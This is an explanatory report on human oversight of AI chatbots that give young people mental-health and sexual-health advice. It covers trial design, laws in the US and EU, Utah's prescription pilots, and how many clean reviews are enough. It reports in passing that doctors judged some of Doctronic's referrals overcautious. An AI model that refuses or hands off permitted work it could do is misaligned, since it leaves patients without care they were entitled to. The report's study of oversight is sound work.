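Dropout is a problem for digital programmes. In *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Werntz, Amado and colleagues (2023) describe human support as a response to high dropout, but they saw little systematic evidence that it works. Chatbots have the same problem, with more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropping out in 17 of the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed.

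A guide may not need to be a clinician. *Outcomes of Best-Practice Guided Digital Mental Health Interventions for Youth* cites a meta-analysis by Leung and colleagues in which people did better with a non-clinician's support than alone, and about as well as with a clinician's. The participants were aged 16 to 64, so this is only indirect evidence about teenagers. If the finding holds for them, a service could use trained youth workers to encourage users to finish a course on anxiety, for example. But it takes medical knowledge to notice that a chatbot has given a girl the wrong advice about a missed pill.

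Some programmes work well enough without a guide that adding one can help only a little. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* reports a trial that randomly assigned people to a programme with a therapist's support, the same programme without it, or a waiting list. The trial didn't focus on young people. Both versions greatly reduced anxiety compared with the waiting list. Only the supported group also improved significantly in sleep and depression. This hints that the therapist's support helped, but one group's improvement can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the groups barely differ.

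According to the scoping review *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, researchers mostly evaluated AI tools for adolescents as a support within care that people delivered or supervised. Some studies found short-term improvements, but it was uncertain how long they lasted. Researchers have mostly studied supervised tools and unsupervised chatbots separately and with different users, so comparing the results can't show what the supervision contributed.

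### A trial of the human role

A trial of whether human involvement makes these services safer or more effective would give every user the same chatbot, hotline numbers and emergency alerts, and randomly assign half of them to have a person involved as well. That person's role has to be specific, because a trial of "human support" in general would not show services what to hire people to do. For example, a nurse might read every conversation about contraception, self-harm or abuse within two hours, and write to the user if the chatbot had got something wrong or missed something.

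A simple count of harmful incidents would make the supervised group look worse, because staff who read conversations will find problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers should read a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which group each user was in. They should also ask all users later whether they had acted on bad advice or come to harm.

The researchers running the trial should tell users truthfully whether staff will read their messages, and compare how many users in each group mention abuse or self-harm. If some users in the supervised group keep these problems to themselves, the nurse might look very effective with those who disclose them, while the others get no help.

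Researchers would count how many users in each group saw a clinician or counsellor, and how many hours the staff worked. Suppose each group had 1,000 users, and 100 got help in the group without a nurse and 150 in the group with one. If the nurse worked 400 hours, that would be eight hours for each additional person helped. Feng and colleagues found no cost-effectiveness analysis in the 31 trials they reviewed.

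The number of users needed depends heavily on the outcome. The percentages below are invented, and the difference in symptoms is the one from the eating disorder trials. Each figure gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

| Outcome | Chatbot alone | Chatbot and staff | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | – | Better by 0.26 standard deviations | About 230 |
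| Reached a clinic or counsellor | 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| Serious harm | 0.5% | 0.25% | About 9,400 |

A trial large enough to detect better moods could therefore easily miss a halving of serious harm. Even combined, the 12 youth trials in Orygen's review, with 2,620 participants, would be far too small. A company with millions of young users could recruit enough participants in a few weeks. A charity would probably have to settle for measuring bad answers that reached users, which are more common than serious harm.

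No trial with young people seems to have compared a chatbot with and without human involvement, at least in mental health. Orygen's review covers research published up to the end of April 2026, and young people used all 13 chatbots in it without human support. The meta-analyses by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are less informative because both excluded trials in which the control group also used a chatbot, so they would have left out a trial of this kind. None of the three reviews focused on advice about contraception or sexual health, so a trial in that area could have gone unnoticed.

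A school district that is about to add counsellor review to its chatbot could run a modest version of the trial at little extra cost by starting the review in half of its schools, chosen at random, one term before the others. Assigning whole schools rather than individual pupils also makes pupils in different groups less likely to compare experiences, but the trial would then need more pupils than the table suggests.

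## What do laws and professional guidance require?

Lawmakers have begun to regulate these services without waiting for a trial to test human involvement. Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots the same year and a stricter one for children in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many other uses of AI, is taking effect in stages. Few of these rules require anyone to read what a chatbot tells a young person.

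| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Binding |
| California SB 243 | A suicide protocol, and notices that the chatbot isn't human | Binding, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | A fuller crisis procedure and other protections for under-18s | Signed, with most duties binding from 1 July 2027 |
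| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

### Information, wellness or treatment

A company can often avoid the stricter rules by describing its chatbot differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. It generally leaves low-risk products alone if their makers promise only general wellness benefits, such as better sleep or less stress. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression falls under device rules, while a similar one sold to reduce stress may not, even if many of its users are depressed.

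Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, takes a similar approach in its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do and how much the software does. An app that displays a leaflet about anxiety is unlikely to be a medical device, but a chatbot that assesses a user's anxiety and chooses exercises to treat it may well be one. The guidance itself is not binding, but it explains how to apply device regulations that are.

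According to Wits University, the guidance on AI medical devices that South Africa's national regulator issued in August 2025 doesn't cover chatbots used for health education, referrals or behaviour change. It therefore doesn't require anyone to check the answers that Sister Unathi, a chatbot, gives young women about HIV prevention. The team behind Sister Unathi still had to follow data-protection law, which meant asking users for consent and signing an agreement with the foreign company that hosts the chats.

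There are good reasons to draw a boundary between treatment and other answers about health. If every answer counted as treatment, a charity might need device approval for a script that a doctor had already checked, and some charities would shut their chatbots down instead. But a user can cross the boundary during a conversation. For example, a teenager might start by asking about sleep and end by describing panic attacks.

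The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compares a therapy chatbot without a clinician to an over-the-counter medicine. Some widely available chatbots already work this way, without the approval or rigorous testing that a medicine would need. People who think of the same chatbot as a friend may see less need for oversight, although the risk to a vulnerable child could be just as great.

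California avoids some of this problem by defining companion chatbots by what they can do. SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service and some video game bots, among others. A general assistant that answers a lonely boy warmly every night would probably qualify, even if its maker advertised it for homework.

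### A licensed professional in charge

Illinois has the strictest rule about who must be involved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, with or without AI. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, keep records or find referrals. But AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The professional must approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

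Illinois bars AI from holding therapeutic conversations, even under a therapist's supervision. In the Therabot trial, staff read every answer, but only after the chatbot had sent it. An Illinois therapist who offered her clients the same arrangement would break the law. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research.

Prior approval is a harder case because the therapist decides what the client sees. The Act allows AI to generate therapeutic recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them. But elsewhere it limits AI to tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication, so it's unclear whether she could send a comforting message that AI had drafted.

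The ban on detecting emotions or mental states could also interfere with safety measures. An automated checker that flags despair in a client's messages seems to violate the Act, even if its only purpose is to alert the therapist. Lawmakers could fix this with an exception for software that alerts a professional to danger.

The Illinois Act doesn't cover peer support, religious counselling, or public self-help and educational materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It therefore strongly protects a teenager who sees a therapist there from being left alone with a chatbot, but may not protect one who confides in a general assistant at all.

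### A crisis protocol

California's laws require companies to prepare for a crisis, but not to have a person on duty. Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. A user injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

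From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts won't show whether users called a crisis hotline, and a high count could mean either that many users were in danger or that the chatbot often showed a hotline number in response to harmless messages.

SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", adds duties towards users under 18. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. The law is less strict than Lecher's description, in which companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

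According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, or do both. The option to notify a parent does not apply if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. A company could therefore comply without telling a parent or having its own staff read the conversation.

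Once the company knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

A company must tell teenagers with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent, and must tell the teenager if it does. OpenAI's published procedure for parental alerts doesn't mention telling the teenager about an alert, so the company may need to add this step by July 2027. The exception for a child at risk of serious harm is sensible, but software can't easily tell from one conversation that a father is violent. The law lets companies decide whether a person should make that judgement.

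### Human oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

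Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and independence, but these requirements do not include prior approval. A clinic might therefore satisfy the Act by having trained staff watch conversations live and switch the chatbot off if it starts giving bad advice. A regulator could reasonably expect much closer checking of a chatbot that adjusts medication.

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices, or because its use falls into one of eight listed categories. Medical device makers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from their trade body MedTech Europe, acknowledges that they didn't get this in the May 2026 political agreement on changes to the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points to a separate proposal that would make device rules the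 main framework, so the details could change again before the duties begin.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Systems on the list of eight categories must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Companies that follow an official EU standard can presume that they meet the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

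The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty burdened small organisations. A small charity will probably welcome the change, but its volunteers need to recognise a chatbot's mistakes as much as hospital staff do.

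### Reporting suspected abuse

The duty to report abuse mostly comes from laws that predate chatbots and apply to people. Every American state requires certain people, typically including teachers, doctors, nurses and social workers, to report suspected child abuse. Some states extend the duty to all adults. In England, schools must have regard to the government's safeguarding guidance, under which staff pass concerns to a designated colleague.

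Duties to report abuse fall on people such as teachers and nurses, so a child's disclosure to a chatbot may trigger no duty until a person sees it. A school counsellor who reads that a pupil's stepfather hits him may have to report it, even if the pupil told the chatbot because he didn't want anyone to know. Before adding human review, a service should therefore train its reviewers in the local reporting rules and explain those rules to its users.

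This could discourage a company from looking at conversations, since staff can't break a duty to report abuse if they never read about it. SB 1119 does little to change that incentive when someone else is abusing the child, because its duty to notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line covers only suicide and self-harm. US technology companies must report apparent child sexual abuse images that they become aware of, but that duty doesn't cover a boy's written account of being hit.

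### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Notices are the easiest of these duties to automate. SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, with a reminder to take a break. In the EU, companies have had to disclose AI interactions since 2 August 2026, a date that lawmakers did not postpone (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

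SB 1119 requires periodic notices in language that suits a child. It also requires companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the children's protections. Under SB 243, by contrast, a company could avoid its duties to minors by not knowing which users were minors. SB 1119 deletes those duties without setting a later date for the deletion, and most new Californian laws take effect on 1 January. SB 1119's own notices for children don't become compulsory until July 2027, so the three-hourly reminder to known minors may lapse for six months, although the crisis protocol for all users remains.

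A notice that the chatbot is a machine helps a teenager who thinks she is writing to a nurse, but it doesn't help one who already knows this and believes the chatbot's wrong answer.

### How the rules apply to three services

The table applies the main rules to three typical services. The answers depend on how each service works and what its operator promises, so a lawyer might disagree with some of them.

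| Duty | Sexual-health information chatbot | School well-being chatbot | General consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed professional, Illinois | No, if it only educates | Yes, if it offers therapy | Probably not, unless it purports to offer therapy |
| Crisis protocol, California | Only if it can act as a companion | Probably | Very probably |
| Human oversight, EU from 2027 or 2028 | Usually not | Only if it is a high-risk system | Usually not |
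| Abuse reporting | Depends on who reads the chats | Yes, once school staff learn of suspected abuse | Depends on who reads the chats and where |
| Notice of AI, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The sexual-health chatbot** is subject to the fewest requirements, particularly if it is scripted, because a menu of answers about contraception is not therapy and is unlikely to count as a companion. A generative chatbot that plays a friendly nurse and remembers its users could count as a companion under California law, so a charity that gives its chatbot a personality might take on new legal duties.

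If California's law does cover the chatbot, then from July 2027 the company must take reasonable measures to stop it from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's physical or mental health, unless it is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Explaining the general rules for missed pills is probably information. Asking the girl which pill she takes and how late she is, then telling her what to do, looks more like treatment, but the chatbot needs to ask those questions to give her a correct answer. A cautious company might have the chatbot send her to a pharmacist instead, but that wouldn't help her much at eleven at night.

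Her message about her boyfriend's anger wouldn't trigger the law's crisis procedure. But the law allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse and other unsafe circumstances, so the company doesn't have to make the chatbot ignore what she said.

The school well-being chatbot is closest to the line between self-help and therapy. Illinois defines therapy broadly enough to include services meant to improve someone's mental health, but exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A chatbot that teaches pupils to plan their revision should be allowed. One that assesses their anxiety and works through a treatment with them probably isn't, and having a school counsellor receive its alerts wouldn't make her the person conducting the therapy. The exemption may also not cover a product available only to pupils whose school has bought it, because the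 materials must be "available to the public".

SB 1119 exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education, but has no similar exemption for schools. It also requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. A company that sells schools a friendly character for pupils to confide in would have to be careful about how it encourages them to return. The school's safeguarding duties may go further than SB 1119, because its staff can call home or visit a pupil even if no parent has linked an account.

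**General consumer chatbots** have some of the clearest duties in California, but can fall outside most rules written for therapy. A character's label may matter more than the underlying software. A company that offers a "psychologist" character to people in Illinois is in a weaker legal position than one whose general assistant is asked about depression, even if both use the same model.

California also limits children's use of these chatbots by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the limits. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, though the company can keep information it needs for the child's safety. A company that doesn't use this exception could make its chatbot worse at recognising hints of danger that a teenager gives over several weeks.

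### Advice from health and children's organisations

Professional bodies ask for more human involvement than most laws require, but their advice is binding only if a law, contract or licensing board adopts it. Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot, writes in an American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that the World Health Organization, the American Psychological Association and others want more clinical oversight and a human in the loop. Darcy recommends extra protections for young people, such as age checks, controls for guardians and policies written for teenagers.

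WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health says people should remain in control of medical decisions. UNICEF's 2021 guidance on AI for children advises against using AI alone to make important decisions about a child, such as a medical diagnosis, and says a person should make the final decision. Neither principle clearly requires a nurse to approve a chatbot's answer about how condoms work, though they become more relevant if the chatbot decides that a child has depression or doesn't need to see a doctor.

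The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisories caution people against using chatbots as a substitute for a qualified mental health professional. They also recommend that products for adolescents remind users that they are talking to AI and encourage contact with people. A company can build those reminders without hiring anyone, but providing a professional is more expensive, and the advisories can't require a company to pay for one.

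In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised at the time. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and how the risks might change if it were available without a prescription or if children used it. The committee's views don't bind the FDA, though they may influence what it asks of manufacturers. Until the FDA authorises a generative mental health device for children, SB 1119's exception for regulated treatment chatbots will be of little use to makers of generative chatbots.

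### Oversight on paper

A company could meet a duty of human oversight by naming a reviewer and giving her a stop button, even if she has far more conversations than she can read. Doctors often miss errors in AI drafts even when they have only 18 to check, so her approval would be weak evidence that the answers were safe, and it might let the company blame her if they weren't.

The AI Act partly addresses this objection. Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee a system, so a regulator could argue that an overloaded reviewer doesn't provide the required oversight. The requirement that overseers have authority should also help a nurse who wants to switch off a chatbot over her manager's objections. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many conversations one person can oversee, and knowing about automation bias doesn't give her more time to read them. The forthcoming technical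 standards could be more specific.

By 2029, large companies whose companion chatbots are open to children must have an independent auditor check whether they follow California's SB 1119. The auditor must describe the company's protections and the tests of whether they work, and certify the findings under penalty of perjury. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An independent audit is a stronger check than a company's own assurance, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

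Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, which probably exempts most charities and school suppliers. Trade groups had complained that an earlier version of the law was burdensome, overlapped with SB 243 and imposed disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The exemption spares small organisations a large expense, but a school may have to check a chatbot itself before buying it.

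Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's creators, suggests in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that regulators should set the level of oversight according to a tool's purpose, risks and demonstrated safety, and enforce it through mandatory reporting and regular audits. In those reports, a service that relies on human reviewers could include how many conversations each reviewer handles per hour and what share of deliberately planted mistakes they catch. Neither Article 14 nor SB 1119 specifically requires these figures, but a school or clinic could require them in its contract.

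## When could human involvement safely be reduced?

European and Californian lawmakers haven't specified what a service must prove before it can cut the staff who supervise its chatbot. Utah has done so for software that renews or issues prescriptions, though not for youth services. Experts on mental health care disagree about whether any amount of proof would be enough.

### Three positions

Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist, thinks a person must always be involved. In an American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, he argues that AI hasn't been shown to evaluate its own work without bias, so outside human experts must judge the results. He was writing about mental health care for all ages, but the case is stronger for young people, who may not recognise bad advice. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of those who asked a chatbot for mental health advice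 had told nobody, so no one else was likely to notice if the advice was bad.

Kleinman's argument supports having outside experts evaluate a chatbot more than it supports having someone approve each answer before a user sees it. The experts can read a sample of conversations and find out what happened to the users. Kleinman also wrote that, as far as he knew, no study of real outcomes had shown AI to be safe and effective in mental health care. The Therabot trial found benefits, but staff read every answer, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would be safe without that review.

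Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, would reduce human involvement as evidence builds up, though he thinks no generative chatbot is ready to work alone in mental health care yet. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters. If they can show that care is at least as good without human involvement, he sees no reason to require it, and he can't rule out that some care would be better without people interfering. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would decide task by task. He would let AI book appointments or explain good sleep habits, but keep close human oversight of diagnosis.

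Companies often collect the evidence on whether their own chatbots need less human oversight, and a company that saves money by cutting staff has a reason to interpret the results favorably. A pilot with a few hundred users also probably won't reveal a harm that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

Some argue that requiring staff leaves some people with no help at all. Luis Wenus, whose company Nolla Health offers AI-issued acne prescriptions, says AI will matter most when it helps people get "care they otherwise would not receive", according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Wenus has a commercial interest, but officials make a similar case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says provider shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. Several of the child-safety professionals in Cha and colleagues'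 study, who had no commercial interest, thought a chatbot was better than nothing for a child who had nobody else to turn to.

A young person whom a supervised service turns away may well use an unsupervised chatbot instead. As an invented example, suppose a nurse can supervise a charity's chatbot for 1,000 users a month, and without her it could serve 10,000. The chatbot seriously harms one user in 2,000 with her supervision and one in 1,000 without it.

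If the other 9,000 would otherwise ask a general chatbot that harms one user in 500, there would be about 18.5 serious harms a month among all 10,000 young people with the charity's nurse and 10 without her. If they would instead ask a good school nurse who harms almost nobody, the total with the charity's nurse would fall to 0.5, while the total without her would still be 10. The charity should therefore ask its users where they would go if it weren't there.

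The access argument also depends on the chatbot doing some good and the service being unable to pay for staff. A charity with one nurse can make this argument much more persuasively than a company that could afford to hire hundreds.

Robert Levenson, a psychologist at Berkeley, objects to comparing AI with perfection. He expects that some users of mental health chatbots will harm themselves without the chatbot detecting it, and wants to know how often the same happens with human therapists. People also miss a lot, which complicates the case for having a person in every service. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed about 70% of the errors in AI-drafted messages. But a nurse and a chatbot together might do better than either alone.

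### Autonomy in stages

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) uses self-driving cars as an analogy to describe three stages by which AI could enter psychotherapy. The paper is about therapy in general, not services for young people. One of its examples is treatment for insomnia.

At the *assistive* stage, AI does small jobs for a therapist, such as collecting a patient's sleep diary before an appointment. At the *collaborative* stage, AI does much of the work under supervision. It might draft a new sleep schedule for the therapist to correct before discussing it with the patient, or hold the conversation while the therapist watches and takes over if necessary. At the *fully autonomous* stage, AI would deliver the whole course of treatment without a therapist directly overseeing it.

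The collaborative stage includes both prior approval and live monitoring, but only prior approval can stop a wrong answer before the user sees it. A service could therefore drop prior approval and still call itself collaborative. Stade and colleagues also warn that busy therapists may stop checking drafts properly, especially if managers give them more patients because AI is helping.

Stade and colleagues expect AI to manage structured treatments, such as a standard insomnia course, before it can manage open-ended ones. By the same reasoning, a youth service could let a chatbot explain the rules for missed pills long before it lets one deal alone with a girl's remark about her boyfriend's temper. The researchers think fully autonomous therapy may never become safe enough to use, because a therapist may have to weigh suicidal thoughts, drug use and an upcoming court date together, or notice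 that a patient is fidgeting. They think assistive and collaborative uses may be more appropriate in the short and medium term.

They would grade mistakes by severity. Missing a mention of suicide would be unacceptable, but getting the name of a patient's partner wrong would be tolerable. They also want researchers to compare AI's error rates with those of clinicians.

Many young people have already skipped the earlier stages. A boy who asks ChatGPT about his panic attacks is using an autonomous system, whether or not anyone has shown that it is ready. Services can skip stages too. Sister Unathi's team moved away from human moderators because of workload and cost, not because a trial had shown that users didn't need them.

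### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing staged autonomy on real patients. In January 2026, the company Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. It verifies the prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. This isn't a youth service, and renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than answering a teenager's questions. But the drugs include contraceptives and psychiatric medication, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

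The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it goes out. In phase three, doctors check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare describes a looser phase two, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

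Accounts of the threshold for leaving phase one also differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total and is now 250 within each medication group. The office must also approve the move out of phase one. The newer rule is better, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the AI would renew antidepressants correctly.

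In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor then reviewed only the cases the first hadn't approved, so this review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

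The chatbot passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals, or about nine for every 100 requests, were overcautious. State officials welcomed the caution and said they weren't rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

These results come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also relied on information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a side effect it hadn't asked about. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

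In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, complained that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous.

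Doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. A youth service can therefore learn from the published results how often doctors agreed with the chatbot, but not what happens to patients when doctors no longer review every renewal.

Utah has also approved pilots by other companies. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's app issues new prescriptions for acne. August AI's prescription refills and Expect Fitness's pelvic floor therapy programme had not begun by early October 2026.

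| Company | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Soon after each prescription | Random sample |
| Legion Health | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

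Nolla's app can choose only from treatments that doctors have approved in advance, and it doesn't accept anyone under 18, even though acne is a typical teenage complaint. Legion's software must pass a patient to a clinician if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

Doctronic's 91%, or even its 97%, would fall short of Legion's standard. That doesn't prove its chatbot is unsafe, because doctors disagree with one another too. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as with each other. If two doctors agree on only nine renewals in ten, most doctors would fail a 98% test. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they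 disagree with each other. A youth service needs the same comparison, because child-safety experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

Utah's rules for pilots like Nolla's also require a return to closer supervision after a severe adverse event. The company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything. A youth service could adopt this rule, but only if it kept enough staff to resume full review at short notice.

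### How many clean reviews are enough?

An agreement rate of 95% or 98% mostly measures ordinary competence. A chatbot could reach that rate and still, once in every thousand conversations, encourage a girl to stay with a violent boyfriend. Staff have to review many more conversations to rule out rare but serious failures.

Suppose staff review *n* conversations chosen at random and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *n* is large, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

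If 5,000 reviewed conversations contain no serious failures, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. That is up to 600 serious failures in a million conversations. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 5,000 reviews aren't enough to show it.

| Clean reviews | 95% upper limit | Possible failures in a million conversations | Time at 50 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
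| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 | 6 months |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 2 years |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 | 6 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 115 years |

A service that wants to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 therefore needs 300,000 reviews with no serious failure. At 50 a week, the most that Flo Health planned to read at random, this would take about 115 years. A single serious failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the service would need about 470,000 reviews.

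The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n* and the service needs 600,000 reviews with no serious failure found. If they notice 30%, roughly the share of errors that doctors caught in Biro and colleagues' experiment, it needs a million.

The sample of conversations that staff review must also be random. If they read only daytime conversations, they learn little about what the chatbot tells frightened teenagers at night. The chatbot has to stay the same throughout the review, because results that combine an old version with a new one may not apply to either.

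If none of Legion's 1,250 reviews contained a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be 0.24%, or about one in 420. On the same assumption, the limit for Nolla's 600 reviews would be 0.5%. Either limit may be acceptable for acne cream, because serious harm is unlikely and a doctor can change the treatment, but both would be far too high for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers.

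Large companies can collect this evidence much faster than charities. Reviewing 300,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 10,000 hours, which is about a year's work for six people or a month's work for 60. Small services could pool their reviews if they used the same chatbot with the same instructions and had similar users.

A small service could also concentrate its reviews on the conversations where serious failures are most likely. Suppose 1% of its conversations concern abuse, self-harm or emergency contraception, and all its serious failures happen in that group. If staff reviewed 3,000 of those conversations and found no serious failures, that would put the failure rate below 0.1% for the group and below one in 100,000 for all conversations. At 50 reviews a week, this would take a little over a year. But it works only if the service can identify the risky conversations, and some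 of the worst failures happen when nobody recognises the risk, so staff would still have to read a random sample of the rest.

Simulations can quickly produce 300,000 conversations and are a good way to find faults before release, but they can't replace reviews of real conversations. Flo Health's automated checker did well on invented cases but did not consistently detect bad answers to real users.

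### What resets the evidence

Reviews that find no problems are evidence about the chatbot version, users and topics reviewed. If any of these changes, the earlier failure rate may no longer apply.

A new model is the most obvious case, because it can be better overall and still worse at something that matters to the service. In KORA's child-safety test, for example, GPT-5.4 scored below the older GPT-5.2. A charity that replaced a cautious model with a newer one might get more correct answers about contraception, but also more confidently stated, made-up answers when the model lacks the information.

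Small adjustments can matter as much as a new model. After doctors found some of Doctronic's referrals overcautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would improve access, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. Doctors would need to check a new batch of renewals, especially those the old version would have referred to them.

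**A new language, age group or topic** also calls for new reviews. A chatbot that gives accurate answers about sexual health in English may do worse in Nepali. A diet plan that suits a 20-year-old may be dangerous for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. If a chatbot that has only covered contraception starts answering questions about drugs, it has no clean reviews on that topic, however many it has on contraception.

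Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after a customer has accepted it, and those changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. A school could guard against this by requiring its supplier to announce changes in advance and pay for new reviews.

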